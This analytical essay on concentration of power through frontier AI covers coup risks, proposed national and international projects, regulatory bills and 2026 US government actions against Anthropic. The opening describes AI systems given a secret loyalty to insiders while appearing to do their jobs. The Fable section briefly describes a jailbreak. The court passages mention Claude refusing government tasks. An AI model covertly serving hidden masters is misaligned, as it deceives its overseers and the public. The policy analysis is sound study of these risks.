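Exclusive access to the best AI systems makes a plot more dangerous. If everyone had similar AI, opponents could use theirs to uncover and resist the plot, but a single project could keep its best systems to itself.

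The AI systems might also be loyal to particular people. A government could openly train military AI to obey the head of state rather than the law. Or a few insiders could give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to do its job while favouring them. Detecting this would take experts with comparable AI, and after a merger most of those experts would work for the project. If the project used the compromised system to help build its successors, they could inherit the loyalty.

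Hadshar describes an invented case in which a company, Apex, gains power over the American government's AI project without a coup. In 2029 the government merges all AI development under a nine-member council, and Apex gets three of the seats. Apex also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president tries to stop Apex from merging with its main rival, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake America, and the attempt fails. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize the council by force but don't need to, because their systems already shape every decision it makes.

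The story is an illustration, and Hadshar lists reasons why events might go differently. For example, AI progress could slow enough for competitors to catch up. She also notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, and that taking over one government is still far from controlling the world.

Aschenbrenner also fears a coup, but expects it to come from the head of a private AI company. In Hadshar's story, executives gain control through the government project that was supposed to restrain them, which is a problem for Aschenbrenner's solution. A merger would put the executives under public authority, but also give them access to the state's information, money and armed forces.

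### Seven safeguards for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a project run by the American government. She takes no position on whether such a project should exist, and sets aside the general problem of concentrated power. Her features mostly address accidents, so it is a severe test to ask how easily a president or project director could remove them.

| Safeguard | How it would work | What a determined leader could do |
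|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Staff report dangerous abilities urgently and can challenge decisions anonymously | Ignore the reports, keep them secret or dismiss the staff |
| Emergency pauses | Any worker can halt a training run, and longer halts need senior approval | Replace the person who carries out the halts |
| Expert board | Congress gives a civilian board power over large training runs and internal uses | Appoint allies, leave seats empty or proceed without asking |
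| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks procedures and another estimates the danger | Deny both teams access |
| Geopolitics division | A separate office tracks rivals and plans for crises, including a coup inside the project | Press the office to exaggerate the threat from China |
| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are keeping to limits on AI | Cut its funding, though foreign partners could continue |
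| Limits on automated research | The board decides how much authority AI researchers may have | Give AI the work and send the human researchers home |

The board is the most ambitious of these. Hastings-Woodhouse models its membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate confirmation and may include no more than three from one party. The existing board can only make recommendations, while hers could refuse permission. The president could order an immediate halt to training, but only her board could approve a restart.

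However, she wants the board to judge technical safety and leave strategy to others. A model that reliably obeyed one man might be safe in that sense. If a president ordered the engineers to restart a run without the board's approval, the board would need a court, Congress or the engineers to stop him, and a court might take months.

The engineers could refuse immediately, so the limit on automated research is more important than it looks. She proposes the limit because people can't properly supervise research that moves too fast. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to do 30 times as much checking. The limit would also keep the project dependent on people who can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. Once AI can do their jobs, the leader no longer needs their consent, and there may be nobody left to halt a run.

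The plan for responding to an internal coup has a similar weakness. It may call for emergency shutdowns or military intervention, which could work against a rogue group of scientists but not against someone who commanded the military.

Forethought suggests limiting a single project to the first stage of training and to safety tests, and requiring it to share models close to its best with several private companies. If the project shared the weights themselves, a leader could not easily take them back. The leader could still refuse to share the next model, and the companies would then fall behind, but they would notice the refusal and have some time to respond. The drawback is that more organisations would hold weights that spies want to steal.

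### International versions

The main attraction of an international project is that other countries can refuse an American president's orders. Forethought argues that a government-led project could turn into a world government because no stronger authority at home could take it over, whereas a private company probably could not. If several governments ran the project together, the others could resist one that became authoritarian. But a coalition would also be stronger than any single country, and it would include some of the states that could otherwise best restrain America from outside.

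Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* models its proposal on Intelsat, the consortium that countries formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. America would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train models using more than 10^27 operations outside the project without its approval.

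America would hold 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that kept to the rules would share another 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to new members. Companies could buy shares but not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so America could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

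If all the shares carried votes, America and the other eight founders would have 67%, barely enough for a major decision. America couldn't make such a decision alone, so the other countries could stop it from officially making the AI loyal to its president. But they couldn't pass anything over American opposition, since together they would have only 48%.

Votes matter only if America respects them, so the proposal adds two physical safeguards. Half the computers would be outside America, and every founder would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, for example with Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a key as one point on a mathematical curve and gives each country a different point. With a suitable curve, any six countries could combine their points to recover the key, but five would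 learn nothing about it.

Secret sharing protects stored weights better than weights in use. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so a president who seized the American data centres might copy the weights while the model was running. The switches could stop him only if they worked before his soldiers disconnected them. The proposal acknowledges that America might refuse the switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. This arrangement would survive an American takeover better because the president couldn't reach the foreign chips, but he would still have the ones in America.

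The author tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option, but has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment. The treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This avoids making the rules permanent before anyone understands the technology, but America and its partners could end up renegotiating them when America needs those partners least.

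Belfield proposes a more gradual route, in which a partnership of America, its allies and private companies would begin with a pilot project and invest more if it worked. The partnership would bring in the remaining frontier projects and seek agreements with adversaries only later. Until then, independent developers could compete with it and expose its failures. Belfield assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous computing power, and concedes that there would be much less reason for the partnership if better algorithms made training cheap.

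The same assumption gives the allies their leverage. Many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on only one to three companies, some of them in allied countries, so those countries could threaten to cut off supplies if a president broke the agreement. Repealing an American law would not remove that threat, but a cutoff would take effect slowly, and a president who already had enough chips for his plans could ignore it.

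## Proposals that regulate developers and also limit the regulator

The American policy analyst Dean Ball opposes almost all regulation of AI, including pauses, bans and rules against algorithmic discrimination, and he doubts that AI will wipe out humanity. Yet he wants the state to help prevent catastrophic misuse, and gives four reasons in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He argues that mass death and destruction are very bad, and that national defence is a large part of why states exist. He also argues that a company has too little incentive to prevent damage many times greater than its own value, and that once a model can serve as a weapon, the national-security agencies will get involved whether or not Congress has passed a law.

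The last reason may matter most to him, because he fears officials will try to keep the best AI for themselves and anyone they think deserves it. He thinks libertarians who deny the dangers are only briefly delaying state control, and should help define a narrow role for the state before officials define a broad one. This directly challenges Patel, who says he knows of no safe design for an AI regulator, because someone has to attempt one if governments will take power over AI anyway.

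### Ball's objection to a licensing office

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) draws on public choice economics, which treats officials, lobbyists and politicians as people with their own interests. Ball worries as much about the regulator being captured by groups that AI threatens as about the more familiar risk of capture by large developers. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies have some of the strongest lobbies in America, and a general AI regulator would give them all a single agency to lobby. Lawyers might ask it to require a human lawyer to check any legal advice from a model. Ball thinks legislators should settle such conflicts openly, because they are political rather than technical.

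A proposal by Representative Pramila Jayapal shows how many purposes a licence can serve. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress and would have to renew it every ten years. The company would have to give a union representative a seat on its board and stay out of search, social media and retail. These conditions may be good policies, but they have little to do with dangerous models, and a company that can't operate without a charter has to accept them.

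Ball also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has had support from both parties but still lacks money and modern computer systems.

Ball doesn't think punishing misuse after the fact, as Howard prefers, is enough either. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to chase each one, and the developer would have little duty to prevent more. But lawsuits could make developers liable for too much, because people will use AI for almost everything and could sue over almost anything. The victim of a telephone fraud, by contrast, can't sue the phone company.

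### How private governance would work

Ball would divide the regulator's job between a public commission with narrow powers and several competing private organisations:

1. A legislature creates the commission, which licenses private regulators that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. Each private regulator publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer may sign up with one or stay out altogether.
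3. The private regulator audits the developer once a year and certifies it if it meets the standards.
4. Certification protects the developer from tort suits, meaning private claims for damages, over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The private regulator can withdraw the protection if the developer breaks the standards. The protection also fails if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
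6. The commission regularly audits the private regulators and decides whether to renew their licences.
7. It can revoke the licence of one that was negligent, for instance by ignoring a developer's violations.

The private regulators would oversee whole companies, because models change almost weekly and compute thresholds soon go out of date.

If a customer used a certified company's model to empty thousands of bank accounts, the victims could sue the customer, but they could sue the company only if it had been at least grossly negligent. The protection would not cover harm from a company's own use of its models, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the attack that began in an internal test.

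When regulators compete, developers have a reason to choose the least demanding one. Ball's remedy is to make a lenient regulator's clients share the consequences of its failures. If companies A and B both choose the lenient regulator C, and C oversees B so poorly that one of B's models does major harm, the commission revokes C's licence. A then loses its protection along with B, though A did nothing wrong. A company that foresees this has a reason to avoid C.

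The threat of revoking a regulator's licence works only if the commission would carry it out. If a regulator certified one of five leading American developers, the disruption from revocation would be manageable, but if it certified all five, revocation would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and the commission might decline to act. The most popular regulator would then be the hardest to punish, and it might be popular because it was lenient. A cap on how many leading developers one regulator may certify would reduce this problem.

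A reckless developer could also decline to join, since the scheme is voluntary. Developers that joined would have less to fear from lawsuits, so the audits would have to make them as careful as the threat of lawsuits does now. Ball is willing to narrow the legal protection, for example by limiting it to incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage. Developers could then still be sued over the catastrophes that most concern him.

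The design is still a strong defence against political abuse. The commission could not forbid a release or write general rules for AI. If a president controlled the commission and disliked a model's answers about tariffs, he could threaten the private regulator that certified the developer, but the most this could do to the developer is remove its protection from lawsuits.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. Government assessors would depend less on the developers but more on whoever runs the government, which is the danger Ball wants to avoid.

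### Dividing power that the state will take anyway

In *Locked Down* (August 2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that tight government control of frontier AI is coming whatever its critics say. He noted that states have repeatedly taken over technologies that threatened their monopoly on force. They failed with encryption because it was too easy to spread, but he argued that frontier AI depends on large data centres, advanced chips and nervous investors, all of which a government can reach. Once in control, the government could use AI to watch for anyone building a rival system.

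Leicht expects government control to grow through steps that each look reasonable. Officials ask companies to consult them, and companies agree because they fear something worse, especially after the government forced Anthropic to suspend models in June. A security agency then starts reviewing models before release. The agency can delay a release by taking longer to test the model, even if it never forbids the release.

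Leicht doesn't think anyone can prevent this, so he wants to spread the power around. He thinks civilian agencies should keep a role, because once officials classify information about models, the intelligence agencies can argue that nobody else is qualified to judge it. He wants Congress to pass a law soon, even an imperfect one, since legislators who wait for a crisis tend to give the executive more power, as they did with the PATRIOT Act. He also wants outside evaluators to become good enough at testing that the National Security Agency can't claim to be the only competent judge. He likes the idea of an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after an accident but cannot regulate directly.

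The evaluators' skill would help only while they had access to the models, and a government could shut them out by classifying a model. Leicht admits that his measures would not stop a determined government. He relies on officials being glad to leave a nearly impossible job to someone competent. Some probably would be, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is evidence that others would not.

### Limits on the power to stop a model

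The version of the FRONTIER Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 contains detailed limits on the regulator. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) sets out how the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model. Trahan revised the bill in November, so these details may not remain in it. They are still useful for testing how well legal limits could restrain a secretary who, for example, wanted to block a model because it criticised his tariffs.

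He would first need to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California's SB 53 does, by number of casualties, amount of damage and named causes. Because the power is limited to named risks, he could not treat unwelcome opinions as a danger. The bill would also have officials set the minimum requirements for companies' safety plans in advance, after public comment, and publishing these criteria prevents him from holding a critic to a stricter standard than a friend.

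The secretary's order would have to state in writing its basis and the conditions for lifting it. He couldn't then replace his reason with a better one if the company disproved it. The company could ask for a fast hearing, at which he would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington, so that he would not be the judge of his own claim.

Deadlines prevent officials from blocking a product by never answering. They matter most under a licensing law, where a company can't release its model without an answer. The July FRONTIER Act would let the release go ahead if officials didn't respond.

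Expiry dates stop an emergency measure from becoming permanent through neglect. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. But a provisional order followed by a final one would last 135 days. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company could fall behind its competitors in that time even if it eventually won its case. A fast hearing therefore protects the company better than an expiry date.

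The bill would also bar any other federal official from restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent a president from taking a weak case to a more compliant agency, but it would not have stopped the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, which rested on different grounds.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the July FRONTIER Act, the government could act first and the company would have to challenge it in court. Anthropic's draft therefore protects developers better against a dishonest commerce secretary, but the need for a court order might delay a halt by days in an emergency. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*,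 argues that the draft could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

A narrowly worded law can also fail to cover the event that prompted it. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to let the Homeland Security Department shut down dangerous AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, but the attack involved an unreleased model and began inside a test.

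### What the Constitution requires

American courts might require several of these limits even if Congress left them out. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether licensing AI models and classifying AI research as secret, two policies they consider sound, would survive a legal challenge.

How far the First Amendment limits AI regulation depends partly on what counts as speech. Drawing on rulings about encryption code, Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the training code that engineers write and discuss. They don't expect the same for weights, which are machine instructions that people can't read as ideas. Courts would probably protect a model's output because it carries the user's message and because listeners also have rights. The model itself would have no rights.

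If the First Amendment covers the release of a model, a licensing law is a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it happens. Courts can uphold such a law if it sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, a judge can review the decision, and the government must justify a refusal. A rule that controls only when, where or how people speak, regardless of what they say, does not need these safeguards.

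Safety tests may not count as content-neutral, though, because a test for help with biological weapons examines what the model writes. A court might then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think a licensing law could survive strict scrutiny. They cite a case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. Some judges might find the risk of losing control of AI too speculative compared with terrorism. If a regulator refused a license because of what a model writes about tariffs, a court would almost certainly strike down the refusal.

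Classifying research would be much harder to defend because the courts presume that a direct ban on publication is unconstitutional. Since the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government has had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet been shown to cause such destruction. The Hugging Face attack gives the government more evidence, but it did the country no irreparable damage.

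A president also can't create a licensing office without Congress. The Supreme Court now expects Congress to clearly authorise any agency decision of major economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has such authority over frontier models in general. They think the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies, is a poor substitute.

Procedures that limit the regulator can also delay its rules for developers. The White House can take 90 days to review an important draft rule and another 90 to review the final version, usually with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. Together these steps can take eight months, not counting the time officials need to write the rule and answer the comments. Approval for the forms an agency uses to collect information can take more than 200 days. A rule could be obsolete by the time it took effect,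 so Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from many of these requirements.

But the comment period also lets outsiders learn what a regulator is planning and object to it. Congress could let urgent rules take effect at once but lapse after six months unless the agency had completed the normal process, including public comment.

### Limits on the state's own use of AI

None of these rules would stop a government from using AI against its own citizens. Amodei proposes several laws that would. One would make autonomous weapons and the systems that direct them answerable to courts and legislatures as well as commanders. Judges or a legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognise and obey legitimate oversight. Human soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and he wants a substitute for that check. He would also ban the domestic use of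 fully autonomous weapons by the army and, ideally, the police.

Another law would bar the government from buying Americans' data in bulk, which Patel says it can now do. That would make mass surveillance harder even if AI made it cheap, but it would not by itself stop an agency from using its own cameras.

Amodei proposes that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as any the government uses in the case. A small firm contesting a fine could then prepare its defence as well as the agency prepared its charges. The right would be hard to apply if the agency used a classified model, and it would not help someone who never learned that the government was watching them.

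The off switch is the weakest of these protections because it works only if a judge can use it before the people with the weapons disable it. The ban on domestic use is easier to enforce early, since legislators can refuse to buy such weapons and journalists can report purchases.

Bills about catastrophic risk can easily leave out rights and liberties. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties organisation, warned in September that industry proposals for outside assessment may miss harms to rights and liberties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

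### Who pays, who publishes and who can stop a release

Outside scrutiny of American developers still depends mostly on the developers' consent. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access much like employees'. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

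The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord with President Trump in September. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

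Three bills in Congress would require outside evaluation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Arrangement | Who evaluates | Who can stop a release |
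|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four outside organisations, each within an agreed scope | OpenAI |
| White House accord | The company's own auditors and outside ones it hires | The company |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, if it judges a model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval |
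| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary |

A company that hires its own auditor can replace one it finds too strict. The July FRONTIER Act would not have prevented this, because each of the largest developers would have hired its own verifier. The government would have licensed the verifiers, as in Ball's scheme, and Congress's auditors would have reported on the verifiers' independence every year. But the largest developers could not have opted out, and the summary includes no protection from lawsuits for them in return. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow in 2025, endorsed this version in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

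The SAFE AI Act would send in government staff to evaluate models, so developers could not choose their own examiners. However, the evaluators and the person who can block a release would then both work for the government. A secretary who wanted a particular result could press his own staff for it more easily than he could press an outside organisation. The MONITOR Act separates the two jobs by having private organisations do the testing and the government make the decision.

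Evaluators also need to be able to publish unfavourable findings. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The July FRONTIER Act would have required large developers to publish a redacted version of their yearly audit. More importantly, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, even if its client objected. The public might still not have learned of the risk if both the company and the secretary kept it private, though Congress would have received a copy of any emergency order.

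Publication alone may not change what a company does. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Under the voluntary arrangements, Anthropic could lawfully release a model even if METR had found a serious danger in it.

The three bills differ widely in how much regulatory power they would create. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced model, so it most resembles the licensing office that Ball opposes. SAFE would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of its research, which Hashim and his co-authors say could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE the strongest of the three.

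SAFE would also give the secretary emergency powers to halt models. These would start almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months. Supporters can defend the early start because AI may become much more dangerous in that time. But until the safety standards were in place, the secretary would have less guidance, and courts would have fewer rules to hold him to. Short expiry dates and fast hearings for these early orders would therefore matter more in SAFE than in either of the other bills.

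None of the three would override stronger state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and reporting, but Trahan's revision keeps the more protective ones. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. With such laws in place, a president who captured the federal regulator could not end all scrutiny of a favoured company. However, companies would also have to satisfy more officials, any of whom might abuse their powers.

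Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so any of these bills would need support from some Republican senators. It would also need the signature of President Trump, whose own officials it would restrain, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

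## How the United States government used its powers over AI companies in 2026

In 2026 federal officials had no law written for frontier models, but they used procurement law to push Anthropic's models out of military work, export controls to force two of those models offline worldwide, and private requests to get a rival to limit a release. These events are the best evidence so far of how officials use power over AI companies, although they come from one administration and mostly concern one company.

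### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons find and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do.

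On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is too dangerous for the military to use and the second implies that the military needs it.

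At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade anyone who did business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, which would have barred a firm that made army boots from using Claude to do its accounts. Within days, civilian agencies including the Treasury and the federal housing regulator stopped using Claude.

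The justification came later, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, wrote it, although Pentagon rules required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. One reason he gave was that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

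### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had made two designations under separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. The laws are similar, but small differences in their wording mattered a great deal.

| | Section 3252, a Pentagon procurement law | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
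| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld by two judges to one, 25 September |

On 26 March, Judge Lin in California blocked the section 3252 designation and the directives from Trump and Hegseth while the case continued. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had punished the company without first giving it a chance to respond.

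Lin did not believe the security rationale. Michael had told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. The company produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon is running it, and the government's lawyers then relied instead on the risk that a future update might be sabotaged. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and Lin found nothing in its records to explain why those tests would not be enough. She also noted that in April officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

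The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the 2018 Act designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a record of the litigation, reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military buys AI during a war. Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June.

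In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude, as Anthropic does, counts as manipulating a product under the 2018 Act even if the company means well. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The judges also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

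The two courts interpreted some of the same events differently. Katsas pointed to occasions when Claude had refused tasks from government users. Lin found that in one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had promptly worked on a fix. Katsas also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Lin, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor a question, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

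Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress was worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

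Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and it was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's injunction still protects Anthropic's other business, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*.

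The Pentagon had a reasonable case for changing suppliers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a military can't depend on a company that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that Anthropic might draw new red lines later (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Lin herself accepted that the Pentagon may buy AI from any company it likes.

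None of this explains why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor could not use it for work unrelated to defence. Those measures did not make any weapon more reliable, and they are the best evidence that officials wanted to punish the company. The appeals court did not endorse them. According to ETV Bharat, the majority had "no quarrel" with the outcome in California, so both courts could be right about the laws they applied.

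People who disagree about regulation found this case easier. Patel joined two supporters of private oversight, Ball and Fathom, in a brief backing Anthropic.

### The voluntary review and the Fable shutdown

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on government access to new models. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the order let developers volunteer a model for a 30-day cybersecurity review before release and gave officials until 1 August to produce a framework. The order stated explicitly that it was not intended to license AI.

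Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5, its newly released model, or the related Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a review of the episode by the law firm Spencer Fane. It couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

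Officials gave no written details of their concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that they spoke of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic understood that the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, this turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

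Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the danger down, but one argument in its statement doesn't depend on its account of the demonstration. No developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so if one narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, hardly any frontier model could stay on sale. A regulator would need to say how much harm a jailbreak must make possible to justify a recall, and nobody had set such a threshold before 12 June.

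Some officials had a broader reason. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes one who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model "locked down" for perhaps a few weeks while the government strengthened its own defences. This is a coherent safety argument, because a delay helps if defenders use the time. The official's account also means that Anthropic had turned down an informal request shortly before it received a compulsory order.

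### Using export law on an online service

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. They had never before applied export controls to an AI model.

The letter relied on rules meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown (2026) found some factual basis for that concern in the models' reported hacking abilities, but called a licence requirement covering every foreigner in every country "without precedent".

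It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything, because people abroad could use Fable but never received its weights. Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover this kind of remote access, according to the Miami Herald. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision. He said officials had based it on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, S&P Global reports. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the department. He added that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. This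 lets the government act quickly in an emergency, but it also lets the Commerce Department act without outside agreement.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions that weekend. On 18 June members of Congress wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick with questions about this new use of his powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

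The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that no border could keep from its users. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this as a response to the order. The advertising may have been, but Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight. They are more convincing when they argue that customers had a new reason to prefer weights they could keep, having just learned that the US government could cut off an American model without warning.

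### The return of the models

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 approved organisations, while Fable stayed offline. He wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

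Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed.

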